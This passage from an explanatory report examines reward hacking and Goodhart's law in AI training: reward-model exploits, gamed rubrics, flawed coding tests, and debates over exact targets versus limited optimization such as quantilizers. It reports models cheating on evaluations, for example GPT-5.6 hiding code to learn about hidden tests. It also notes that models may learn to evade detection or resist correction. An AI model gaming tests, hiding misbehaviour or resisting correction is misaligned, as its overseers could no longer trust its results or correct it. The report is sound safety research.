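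Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 attacks to the training data, paired each with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. This required no new human labels. After two rounds, the same kind of attack no longer succeeded. A policy trained on the new reward model stayed better than the original policy for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. Its best quality was only slightly higher, so the main effect was to delay the decline in quality. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

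The attacker can only find answers that the two reward models disagree about, so, like an ensemble, it misses errors that the models share. Exploits may also remain after the attacker fails after two rounds, because a different search might find them.

In these experiments, disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score on the attacker's answers but almost none (−0.05) on ordinary answers. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find exploits, but penalizing it throughout training may add noise to the comparison of ordinary answers.

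*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained on adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the original model and that a language-model judge preferred them. Increasing adversarial training beyond a medium amount brought no significant further gain. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an auditor to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity, then use it to lower the reward of suspicious answers. They found that a policy trained to game coding rewards also became more sycophantic, though it was not directly rewarded for that. An auditor trained in one area also helped suppress exploits in others.

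*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that a policy can maximize its reward without a KL penalty if the reward model is made pessimistic. This moves the caution from the optimizer to the target, but does not make the target exact.

### Which errors matter most?

A rubric replaces a reward model's single judgement with a list of criteria for each prompt, such as "identifies the condition as an emergency". A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share:

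$$U = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Developers can read and correct the criteria, which they can't easily do with a reward model's internal calculations.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy about the best answers matters most in such a reward. Its formula for KL-penalized training lets us compare two faulty rewards. Suppose the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reward reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, and the other reverses the order of the better half. The table gives the average true quality of the policy's answers.

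| Reward | Penalty β = 0.2 | β close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order throughout | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Worse half reversed | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Better half reversed | 0.63 | 0.50 |

All three policies in a column have the same KL divergence from the original model. Reward errors on bad answers hardly matter, because the policy soon stops giving those answers, but errors on the best answers eventually cancel the whole gain.

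Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers from stronger models and add rubric criteria that distinguished them. On health questions, this raised the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. Quality peaked early and fell quickly with the initial rubrics, but held up much longer with the refined ones before falling late in training. The refined rubrics still matched the judge's choice on fewer than half of the pairs of good answers, counting ties as errors. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so the win rates may partly reflect its own preferences.

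### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A rubric can fail because the verifier applies it wrongly or because the rubric omits something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these causes by training the same policy with a weak verifier and a strong one, then having three frontier models judge the results.

With the weak verifier, the policy increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. A common verifier error was accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench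 score was still rising when training ended.

By that measure, the fall had disappeared. But the same panel gave a very different verdict when it judged answers without a rubric. With the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, and without it, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
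|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain. It is much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated, so the policy learned to write long answers packed with claims. The models of incomplete proxies that Neth studies would predict this, since length and accuracy compete. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting and used models rather than people as judges, but the gap is large.

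They also found a way to detect the peak without a panel, by measuring how likely the policy is, given only the question, to produce the answers it would produce if it were also given the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising.

### Changing the rubric's rules

The way a rubric adds up its criteria can be a weakness too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), policies trained on medical rubrics met more of the criteria than the untrained model but did worse on physicians' separate criteria. One answer to an emergency didn't mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. Under a weighted sum, an answer can miss the most important decision and make up the points with unrequested advice. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer had to meet them together recovered a third of the loss, while shortening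 the answers recovered almost none.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random 30–50% of the grading criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A policy that begins every answer with a neat summary to satisfy "well-organized" then isn't always rewarded for it. If a requirement appears in three separate criteria, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight, so they also tried dropping similar criteria as a group.

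In the science runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score from a stronger judge peaked near step 200 with or without dropout. It then fell by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with about 30% dropout and 16.4 with about 50%. Gains were smaller on medical questions, where the smallest model gained nothing from 50% dropout.

### Updating the reward as the policy changes

A fixed reward also becomes outdated, because the policy starts to give answers unlike those the reward was built from. Zhang and colleagues call new human feedback the standard remedy, but say it is slow and expensive to collect. New labels can correct exploits the policy has already found, but further optimization may lead to new ones. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeated labelling but didn't test it, so it is much less clear how far new human labels move the peak than how far adversarial training does.

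Automated updates take less human work. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training, using the policy's own responses. It also tests the verifier by deleting the passage that supposedly earned a point, and sometimes the verifier still awards the point. Removing this undeserved credit can change whether training encourages or discourages an answer.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

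For some tasks, a program can check the result directly, so the reward needs no learned judge. Developers call such rewards verifiable, and they are the closest that current practice comes to an exact target.

Formal proof is the best case because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If the checker has no bugs, no amount of searching will produce an invalid proof that it accepts. The error in the 2e bound is then zero, provided the designer wants a valid proof of the formal statement.

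But the designer usually starts with a question in ordinary mathematics, which someone has to translate into a formal statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that for every even number n above 2 there are two numbers p and q such that p and q are prime and p + q = n. If the translator instead writes "if p and q are prime, then p + q = n", the statement can be proved in one line by setting both p and q to 4. Because 4 isn't prime, the "if" condition is false and the whole statement is true. The checker correctly accepts this proof, and a system rewarded for accepted proofs would find it long before it proved the real conjecture.

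A person can at least guard against this by reading only the statement, which may be one line long even if the proof has thousands of lines.

### Code and its tests

Tests for code leave a larger gap because they check only some inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a program could pass a hundred tests by storing their answers. Tests can also reject correct programs.

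OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how hard such errors are to avoid. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI later audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

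In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details that a correct solution didn't need. For one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't named in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The audited problems weren't a random sample, so the flaw rate for the whole set is probably lower, but the 82 or so flawed problems alone make up 16% of the set. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

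These flaws make tests reject good code rather than accept bad code, but they could still cause harm if a developer used the tests as a reward. When honest solutions to a problem always fail, training can reward only guessing, remembering or cheating. OpenAI found signs of remembering in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't specify.

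Cheating has become common enough to affect measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks, and the model exploited the test environment in some of them. In one task, it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

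| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. This was an evaluation, so it doesn't show how the model learned to cheat, and METR notes that prompts and task instructions also affect how often models cheat. But training on the same tests would reward any cheating the developer failed to detect. The quality of the reward would depend on the cheating detector as well as the tests, and optimization could exploit mistakes in either. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection.

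### What can be exact today

Programmers can cover every possible input, not just a hundred tests, by proving that a program meets a formal specification. But the specification, like a formal mathematical statement, may not capture what its author intended. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input, and perhaps limit the running time.

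When developers can state a task formally, they can check exactly whether an output satisfies the statement, but not whether the statement captures what they want. For a sorting program, a careful reader can probably verify that too. For medical advice or a useful summary, nobody has an exact statement or an exact check, and strong optimization can find errors in the approximations used instead.

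## Which strategy do its proponents consider tractable, and why?

Developers can specify a few tasks exactly, but most only roughly. People who favour exact targets hope that theory will let developers specify the concepts needed for alignment exactly too. People who favour limits on optimization want systems that are safe even if that never happens. Neither side has a proof, so they argue mostly about what kind of thing human values are and how powerful AI systems will become.

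### Vague ideas that became exact

Wentworth's main evidence that alignment concepts have true names comes from the history of science. Temperature, heat, force, pressure and electric charge began as vague intuitions, and each now has a robust definition and instruments that measure it. He gives similar examples from mathematics, including probability, continuity and causality. Mutual information, his example of a measure that an eavesdropper can't defeat, has the same kind of history.

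He admits that there are few people like Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, or Judea Pearl, who formalized causality. But he takes some encouragement from this, because if few people with such skill have tried to find a true name for human values, the lack of one today is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The list contains only successes, so it can't show how often a vague idea turns out to have an exact formulation. One reader of Wentworth's essay thought that even some of the successes were evidence against the claim, since gravity has turned out to be messier than every theory of it so far implied. The same reader worried that the claim can't be tested, because its supporters can blame any failure on having started with the wrong concepts. Wentworth says he would change his mind if many smart people with strong incentives looked hard for a true name and failed, which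 he would count as evidence of real messiness.

### Is the pointer to human values messy?

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, agreed with Wentworth that some parts of the problem will need clean concepts, but doubted that the pointer to human values is one of them. Steiner considers some of his intuitions real values and others biases, and he doesn't sort them in any tidy way. A rule for finding out what he wants would have to sort them too. He allowed that a good rule would still be much simpler than everything stored in his brain.

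Wentworth replied that the line between values and biases will look messy to anyone who hasn't found its true name, whether or not it really is. As an undergraduate in systems biology, he had told his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology is inherently messy, and he now thinks he was completely wrong.

He also returned to the nail market, his example of a pointer with a clean mathematical description. He suspects that most people before the mid-20th century would have called markets inherently messy too.

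Steiner objected that a factory's revenue is a good guide to the quality of its nails only in conditions close to today's, and would stop being one if the factory's owner became too clever or the economy too irrational. Wentworth answered that his pointer was the whole market with its reputations, not revenue. Economists have a theory of efficient markets, so they know when this pointer will fail, such as when an owner is smart enough to get around the market. This is a good defence of true names in general, because a theory with known failure conditions is much safer to rely on than a rule of thumb. But it makes the nail market a less encouraging model for alignment, where the worry is an optimizer clever enough to get around the rules.

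Steiner framed the dispute in terms of file compression. A billion-bit file might compress to 100 million bits. If the file has something like a true name, a few simple patterns explain most of it and the rest is noise. If it is a total mess, simple patterns explain little, and most of the compressed file consists of large, interdependent programs whose output would be very different if a few bits changed. He also described a case in between, where each layer of more complex rules explains a bit more.

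Wentworth accepted the comparison but pointed out that a file nobody can compress further is mostly random bits. He argued, more tentatively, that anything without simple structure can be treated as noise, which is simple to describe. For example, if any of a billion butterflies could change a hurricane's course, a forecaster who misses a few dozen of them learns nothing from watching the others and might as well treat their combined effect as random.

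Forecasting can work without the random-looking details, but a target has to get them right. For example, a phone number may have no pattern, but dialling a different random number reaches the wrong person. Another reader asked whether the butterfly argument holds under optimization, since an optimizer can make many small effects add up in one direction, which would not happen by chance.

### A question about what people ought to want

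Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, sided with Steiner for a different reason. He is optimistic that scientists will eventually work out how people form their preferences, but he thinks this knowledge won't settle what an AI should do when those preferences conflict or rest on mistakes. Someone has to decide how to handle such cases, and that decision depends on people's preferences about how an AI should learn values, which are as messy as their other preferences. He said he had low confidence in all of this.

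When a reader disagreed, Byrnes asked for an exact specification. The reader offered a rough one, in which the AI would predict what a person would do without its help, generate some small variations, and predict how much the person would approve of each one now and afterwards. It would then recommend the variation for which the lower of the two approvals was highest. The reader immediately noticed that a series of steps that each seemed reasonable might gradually turn the person into somebody else, who would also approve. Byrnes suspected that fixing all such problems would make the specification rather messy.

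A designer could avoid defining human values by aiming for corrigibility, one of the alternatives on Wentworth's list. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that this has the same problem. An AI that lets people correct it must not talk them out of wanting to, so it must distinguish advice from manipulation. He thinks people make this distinction by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies about what a button does to someone who then presses it, people attribute the action to Bob.

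This way of thinking treats a person's will as having no earlier causes. That view makes less sense the better an AI can predict people, because the AI can see that everything they want depends on their biology and surroundings, including what the AI says to them. So Byrnes expects a very capable AI to find the concept of manipulation less and less useful, and he looks for a replacement that doesn't depend on free will.

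Byrnes finds problems with each candidate. Penalizing an AI for changing what people want, compared with what they would want if it did nothing, would also penalize it for giving them true information, since that changes what they want too. A designer could instead build an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. But Byrnes wants AI to explain difficult discoveries to people, and he doubts that it could do this well without caring whether they understood. What people believe affects what they want, so an AI that cared about their understanding would also be steering what they want. He currently guesses that corrigibility, empowerment and manipulation have no true names, or none that would be useful for alignment.

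Wentworth's best argument that corrigibility does have one is in his reply in the comments. He thinks a general intelligence probably works by splitting problems into smaller ones and giving each to a copy of the same problem-solving process. Suppose one process has to dry a sweater as part of the larger goal of its owner looking nice that evening. It might finish faster by taking over attention meant for the larger goal. If this happened all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated. So any working general intelligence must have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that there is one natural method. He calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't describe the method.

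Byrnes doubts that the brain has such separate parts. He thinks a person drying a sweater keeps the larger plan in mind throughout, and learns from the times they lose track of it. For AI, this suggests only the familiar plan of having the system keep its supervisor's wishes in mind. Another commenter noted that in people the same rewards train both the overall planning and the work on each subgoal. An AI and its supervisor don't share rewards in this way, so a rule that keeps the parts of one mind working toward the same goal might not do so for an AI and a person.

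*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers one way to limit optimization, which is to stop updating an AI's desires at some point so that it doesn't learn to game its feedback. Byrnes thinks this can help, but what the AI ends up wanting may then depend on the path its learning happened to take, and the AI has to extend its concepts to situations for which it never got feedback. He has no elegant solution to these problems and doesn't conclude that limits are the easy option.

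### Why uncertainty might be easier to learn than values

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) gives the most direct argument that limiting optimization is tractable. To optimize hard, a system has to predict how people would judge outcomes unlike any it has encountered, which is difficult because human values are complex. A softer optimizer only has to detect that an outcome is unfamiliar. It could do this with a very simple rule, becoming more uncertain the further a situation is from anything in the training data.

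Suppose a system learns to run chemistry experiments from examples that people have rated, none of which involves releasing chlorine into the building. A system that relied on its knowledge of values would have to infer that this is terrible, whereas Gillen's would only have to detect that nothing like it appears in the examples. Its designers wouldn't need to anticipate and provide ratings for every possible disaster. Gillen also wants to set the limit from a measurement of how reliable the system's knowledge is, instead of choosing it by hand.

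The simple rule depends on how the system measures distance. A plan can resemble the training examples in most ways but differ in the one way that matters, and optimization will favour such plans if they score well. Yudkowsky's warning that uncertainty can be a flawed proxy also applies to distance.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* lists other problems. Tests on ordinary situations reveal little about situations that never occur in training. A model trained to optimize softly might only pretend to do so. The method also allows strong optimization only when the system is very certain about values, so it would greatly limit what the system could do until researchers had much better ways of learning values. Anyone who needs a more powerful system therefore still faces the difficulty of defining what people want.

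Gillen has since said on his author page that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. This post is from January 2023, but he doesn't specify there which of its arguments, if any, he has given up.

### Does mildness only slow the problem down?

Gordon Worley is pessimistic about both strategies. In an essay on Goodhart's law, he doubted that a system could ever optimize the true target, because it has only observations. He also doubted that mild optimization would help, because he didn't see how a system that optimized so little could do better than choosing at random.

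David Manheim, co-author of the four-part classification of Goodhart's law, thought Worley worried too much about over-optimization. He thought Worley had dismissed quantilizers too quickly, since they do optimize and are much less exposed to the problem. He also thought an AI's model of the world could be made accurate enough, which would leave the task of matching measured goals to true ones. That task is hard, but he saw no reason to think it impossible. A system could also pursue several human goals and act only when it could improve some without making any others worse.

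The comparison with random choice is the weaker of Worley's objections. A quantilizer doesn't choose at random among all possible actions, and in Gans's example a single bit of selection was much better than none. Another reader pointed out that someone who helps a friend with an essay without trying as hard as possible isn't acting at random.

Worley responded with a better objection, that mild optimization reduces the bias towards overrated options but doesn't remove it. He therefore wouldn't expect it to help unless the damage had a finite limit however strong the optimization became. The quantilizer's cost bound is such a limit for any fixed q, but it grows indefinitely as q shrinks, so it protects people only while somebody keeps q from getting too small.

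One participant questioned whether the bias matters. An AI that can tell which of two options is better, but never estimates how good either one is, can't be disappointed because it has no expectations. It still makes the same choices as an AI that does estimate, and does the same damage if both have the wrong goal. Worley suspected that a similar problem would affect rankings, though he knew of no proof. The ten-action example of the optimizer's curse supports him, because an agent with the same ranking and no numbers would make the same bad choices.

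Worley and Manheim also differed on how AI would develop. Manheim thought the first AI systems to surpass humans might level off far short of unlimited optimization, in which case reducing the problem would be enough. Worley expected AI to improve itself too fast for people to notice and correct mistakes, which would make a partial remedy much less useful.

### The case for a limit on general-purpose AI

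A more recent argument for limiting optimization starts from the claim that an exact target is out of reach. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, identify two gaps between what developers want and what they get. The training objective doesn't fully capture what the developers want, and the trained model doesn't fully satisfy the objective. They divide the second gap into three errors:

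$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \text{optimization error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

Here 𝓛 is the loss that training is meant to minimize, f̂ is the trained model and f* is the best possible one. In practice, optimization error is never zero because training stops before it finds the best available model, estimation error because training uses limited data, and approximation error because no real model can represent every function.

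El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that strong optimization makes such gaps harmful if the error has heavier tails than the true value. Nobody can write down the true value of a general-purpose system's behaviour, so developers can't measure those tails or know in advance where more optimization will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues expect that past this point a capable agent would resist correction, because being corrected would stop it from scoring well, and the loss of control could then be permanent. They conclude that developers need a "principled limit", and suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity so it can't be optimized beyond a certain point.

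The argument has a gap, because an inexact target isn't necessarily dangerous. The 2e bound shows that a proxy is safe to maximize if its error is small everywhere. Maier and colleagues reply that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so its error can grow in many directions. This makes large errors plausible for a general-purpose system but doesn't prove they will occur, and Maier and colleagues call harmful optimization only a "plausible default".

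Leaving a safety margin is also hard when nobody can locate the point where further optimization becomes harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives a reason to limit optimization but no method for choosing the limit. Gillen's method and Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule do produce a number, but both require some bound on how wrong the proxy is. Reducing a policy's capacity isn't a simple way to limit optimization either, since the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiments exploited its reward model no more than the smaller one.

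### The temptation to turn the limit up

Even a well-chosen limit protects people only if developers keep to it. A commenter on Gillen's post warned that developers will always be tempted to let a system optimize a little more. Each increase will probably do little damage, and by the time somebody notices that the system has crossed a threshold, it may be too late. Gans's example shows how this could look to a developer who sees only the proxy:

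| Sample from | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Top 50% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| Top 4% | 0.630 | 0.65 |
| Top 2% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The first increase in optimization raises both the proxy score and the true value. Each later increase raises the proxy score slightly and lowers the true value, so the developer sees only a rising proxy score while the system becomes worse than one that doesn't optimize at all.

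Gillen agreed with the commenter and listed the temptation to change the limit as a weakness of his method, though he hoped developers would be less tempted if the limit came from theory than if someone had picked it by hand. A derived limit is easier to defend to a manager, but the derivation won't prevent a company from raising the limit if it believes its competitors have chosen a higher one.

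An exact target would avoid this conflict, because more optimization would then give developers more of what they want. This is probably the best practical argument for looking for one. Competition could still hurt the search, since a company with a rough proxy that sells well has little reason to wait for a theory.

### How quickly does the problem get harder?

One reader of Wentworth's essay thought the choice depended on how much pressure, if any, AI systems will face to resist correction as they become more capable, which nobody knows yet. The reader wanted to know at what level of capability this pressure starts and how steeply it then rises. If there is no such pressure, ordinary training would be enough. If it rises moderately, developers would need better oversight and better ways of detecting bad behaviour. They would need true names only if it rises without limit.

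This would also answer another reader, who asked why alignment needs true names when the rest of AI research doesn't use them. Researchers use words like "agent" and "reward" loosely in most of their work, and little goes wrong because their systems don't search hard enough to exploit the imprecision.

The first reader suggested judging the difficulty by a related problem, getting a model to report what it actually knows. Someone who expects the simplest methods to work probably thinks alignment is fairly easy, while someone who thinks the problem requires a method that works in the worst case probably thinks alignment needs new foundations. This comparison clarifies where people disagree but doesn't settle who is right.

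### Values that nobody optimizes against

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects an assumption that usually underlies both strategies, which is that an AI searches for plans that score highly with the part of it that evaluates plans. He calls that part a grader, and he doesn't believe anyone will build one that can withstand a search through every possible plan. He sees this as a reason not to build AI that searches for high-scoring plans, and he doesn't think people work that way either.

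He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. The son might care about working hard, or he might care about whether she judges him to be working hard. A son who cares about working hard gains nothing by fooling her, while one who cares about her judgment benefits from any plan that fools her, so she would have to judge correctly every plan he could ever think of.

Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on a person's decisions. Someone who likes candy has thousands of small habits and associations that lead them to pick it up, plan to buy it, or salivate when they hear the word. If they stopped salivating, they would still like candy. Values of this kind don't need to be exact, because people use them to guide the search for plans rather than as the target to maximize.

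An agent that can think about its own thinking will also avoid fooling itself. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that looking for a plan that merely convinces it there will be many diamonds won't produce any, so it has no reason to look. Turner finds support for this in his own life. He cares about his brother imperfectly, and he doesn't believe that becoming much smarter would lead him to ruin his brother's life. (He published this argument with a note that he now found its presentation somewhat confused.)

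Turner had criticized quantilizers too, asking what the base distribution and the threshold should be. Gillen answered that the base distribution should imitate people and the threshold should depend on how uncertain the system is about values. Gillen also objected that any useful agent must be doing something equivalent to optimizing against an internal grader, and that Turner and his co-author had offered no concrete alternative.

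Turner replied that Gillen had misunderstood the term. An agent can use a grader without having high grades as its goal. For example, someone might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He is using his judgement to have fun. If his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, he would gladly accept one that tricked him into rating it highly. Turner added that he had described an alternative in other essays. Gillen apologized and agreed to remove the paragraph, though he thought he probably still didn't understand the distinction. He wondered whether Turner's preferred agent was a bit like a soft optimizer.

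Turner's sketch of such an agent gives this guess some support. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes at a time, and adopts the first that leads to more diamonds. This search is much weaker than one through all possible plans, so some of the safety may come from optimizing less. Turner himself attributes the safety to what the agent wants, and says that being good at achieving goals is separate from searching for the highest score.

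Another critic argued that Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose a designer wants an AI to make diamonds, and the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the designer's. If the AI finds a clever way to make lots of what it calls diamonds, it isn't fooling itself, but the designer may see the result as a loophole. Turner doubts that such differences usually matter. If his child liked mocha and he liked lattes, the child wouldn't look for ways to exploit the difference. He accepts that an AI with very different values, such as one that cared only about paperclips, would be a disaster.

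Turner's strategy still requires an AI's values to be close enough to what people want, and his examples don't show how close they must be. Those examples involve people, who consider only a few plans at a time and have limited power over each other.

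## Can the two strategies be combined?

The simplest way to combine the two strategies is to improve the target as far as possible and then optimize it only as hard as its remaining errors allow. The strategies are linked because how hard a quantilizer should select depends on how accurate its proxy is.

### Mildness as caution about the target

The usual argument for quantilizers starts from hidden costs. Jessica Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* arrives at the same design from doubts about the target. Suppose a designer wants to maximize an unknown V and has only an estimate, U. The designer also knows that U is accurate on average for actions from the base distribution γ:

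$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\,|U - V| \;\le\; k$$

An adversary knows how the agent chooses and picks the worst V that satisfies this condition. It has no reason to put V above U anywhere, so in effect it distributes hidden losses among the actions, with a budget of k. Losses on rare actions use little of this budget. Making a one-in-a-million action worse by 1,000 points uses only 0.001 points of it.

Taylor shows that the agent's best defence is to spread its choice over many actions, using a quantilizer for some q. If even that policy can't guarantee a positive V, the agent should do nothing. So a quantilizer does what a cautious maximizer would do if it knew only that its target was accurate on average.

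A commenter on Gillen's post about soft optimization pointed out that this applies beyond quantilizers. Almost any sensible regularizer, a rule that holds an optimizer back, is the best policy against some adversary. Statisticians have long known similar results. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) gives conditions under which penalizing a complicated regression model is equivalent to protecting it against adversarial changes in the data.

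*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) works out the adversary for policies with a KL penalty. If the penalty has strength β, the trained policy π allows for a drop in each output's reward of

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀ is the original policy. The allowance is larger for outputs that training has made much more likely, and a weaker penalty allows for smaller drops.

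The commenter concluded that the main question is which regularizer matches the errors people are worried about. Algebra answers this for three of the limits covered so far, taking the error to be the amount by which the proxy overrates an output.

| Limit | What must be true of the error under the base distribution | Most that the error can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Its average size is at most k | k/q |
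| Chi-squared penalty | It averages zero, with a standard deviation of at most s | s√χ² |
| KL penalty of strength β | The average of e^(error/β) is at most 1 | β × KL |

This explains why a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. With a power-law error, the exponential average in the last row is infinite for every β, so the condition never holds. The error's ordinary average can still be small, in which case the quantilizer's guarantee applies.

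Developers can also train against the adversary directly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all the rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy. The developer chooses r, and a higher r means trusting the proxy more.

### A better target allows more optimization

Taylor's reading also gives a way to choose q. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so if the proxy's average error is k under the base distribution, it is at most k/q under the quantilizer. Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average U of 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer guarantees an expected V of at least

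$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q}$$

A smaller q reduces the first loss and increases the second. The guarantee is highest when the two losses are equal, at q = √(2k), where it is 1 − √(2k).

| Average error (k) | Best q | Optimization pressure | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.3 bits | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.90 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.99 |

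Improving the target therefore helps even if the target never becomes exact. Each time the designer cuts the average error to a quarter, the agent can safely use one more bit of optimization.

The formula also shows that a limit is unnecessary when the designer knows the target is accurate enough for every action. Suppose the designer knows that U never overrates any action by more than e. Maximizing U then guarantees a V of at least 1 − e, which is better than the best quantilizer's guarantee if e is less than √(2k). If the average error k is 0.005, this threshold is 0.1, so with e = 0.05 the maximizer guarantees 0.95 and the quantilizer only 0.90. If the designer knows only the average error, the quantilizer has the better guarantee.

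An average is much easier to measure than a maximum. Suppose no error can exceed 1, and a designer checks 10,000 ordinary actions and finds an average error of 0.005. By Hoeffding's inequality, the designer can be 95% confident that the true average is below 0.0172. With that bound, the best q is 0.19, which gives a guarantee of 0.81.

But the guarantee covers only the average V, so individual actions may still be disastrous. With k = 0.02 and q = 0.2, the chosen actions have an average U of 0.9, and their average V can be up to 0.1 lower. That gap could come from a small shortfall on every action or from one chosen action in nine being worthless. This may be fine if the worst outcome is a cold cup of coffee. If catastrophes are possible, the designer has to give them values far below zero, which makes the checks much less informative. For example, if one action in 100,000 is 1,000 points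 worse than its score, that alone adds 0.01 to k, but a sample of 10,000 actions has a 90% chance of containing no such action.

### Setting the limit from measured reliability

Gillen's method generalizes this calculation. His system gives each action a probability distribution over its true value instead of a single score, so its estimates can be more certain for some actions than for others.

The designers test these predictions on actions from the base distribution to get a generalization bound, an upper limit on their average error. They measure error as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave the true answer. If the average surprise is at most B under the base distribution, it is at most B/q under any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. When the possible values are continuous, surprise can be negative,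 and Gillen adds a constant to correct for this. The system then considers every value function that fits within this limit and chooses the policy whose worst case across those functions is best.

For example, suppose every action is either good or bad and B is 0.01 nats. At q = 0.1, the average surprise over the chosen actions can't exceed 0.1 nats. If the system gives each of those actions a 99.9% chance of being good, each bad one contributes 6.9 nats of surprise, so at most 1.4% of them can be bad. At q = 0.01, the limit is ten times as high, and up to about 14% of them can be bad.

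When the system assigns an action only an 80% chance of being good, learning that the action is bad adds just 1.4 nats compared with learning that it is good, so the same limit allows about five times as many mistakes. The best policy may therefore avoid some of the highest-scoring actions if their estimates are too noisy, whereas an ordinary quantilizer would keep them. In Gillen's toy examples, the best policy was often an exact quantilizer but sometimes left out the highest-ranked actions.

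The bound may be much too cautious. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that recognizes handwritten digits, whose actual error rate was around 1.8%. If a bound on k were also nine times too high, a designer would have to assume an average error of 0.045 for a proxy whose true average error was 0.005. The best q would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the guarantee would fall from 0.90 to 0.70.

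Testing on held-out examples gives a tighter bound, but somebody has to supply the true value of each example. If people do this by rating outcomes, the test measures the gap between the system's predictions and the people's ratings, so an action that fools every rater adds nothing to the measured error. This is Wentworth's problem of labels that record what looks good, which Gillen's method doesn't solve.

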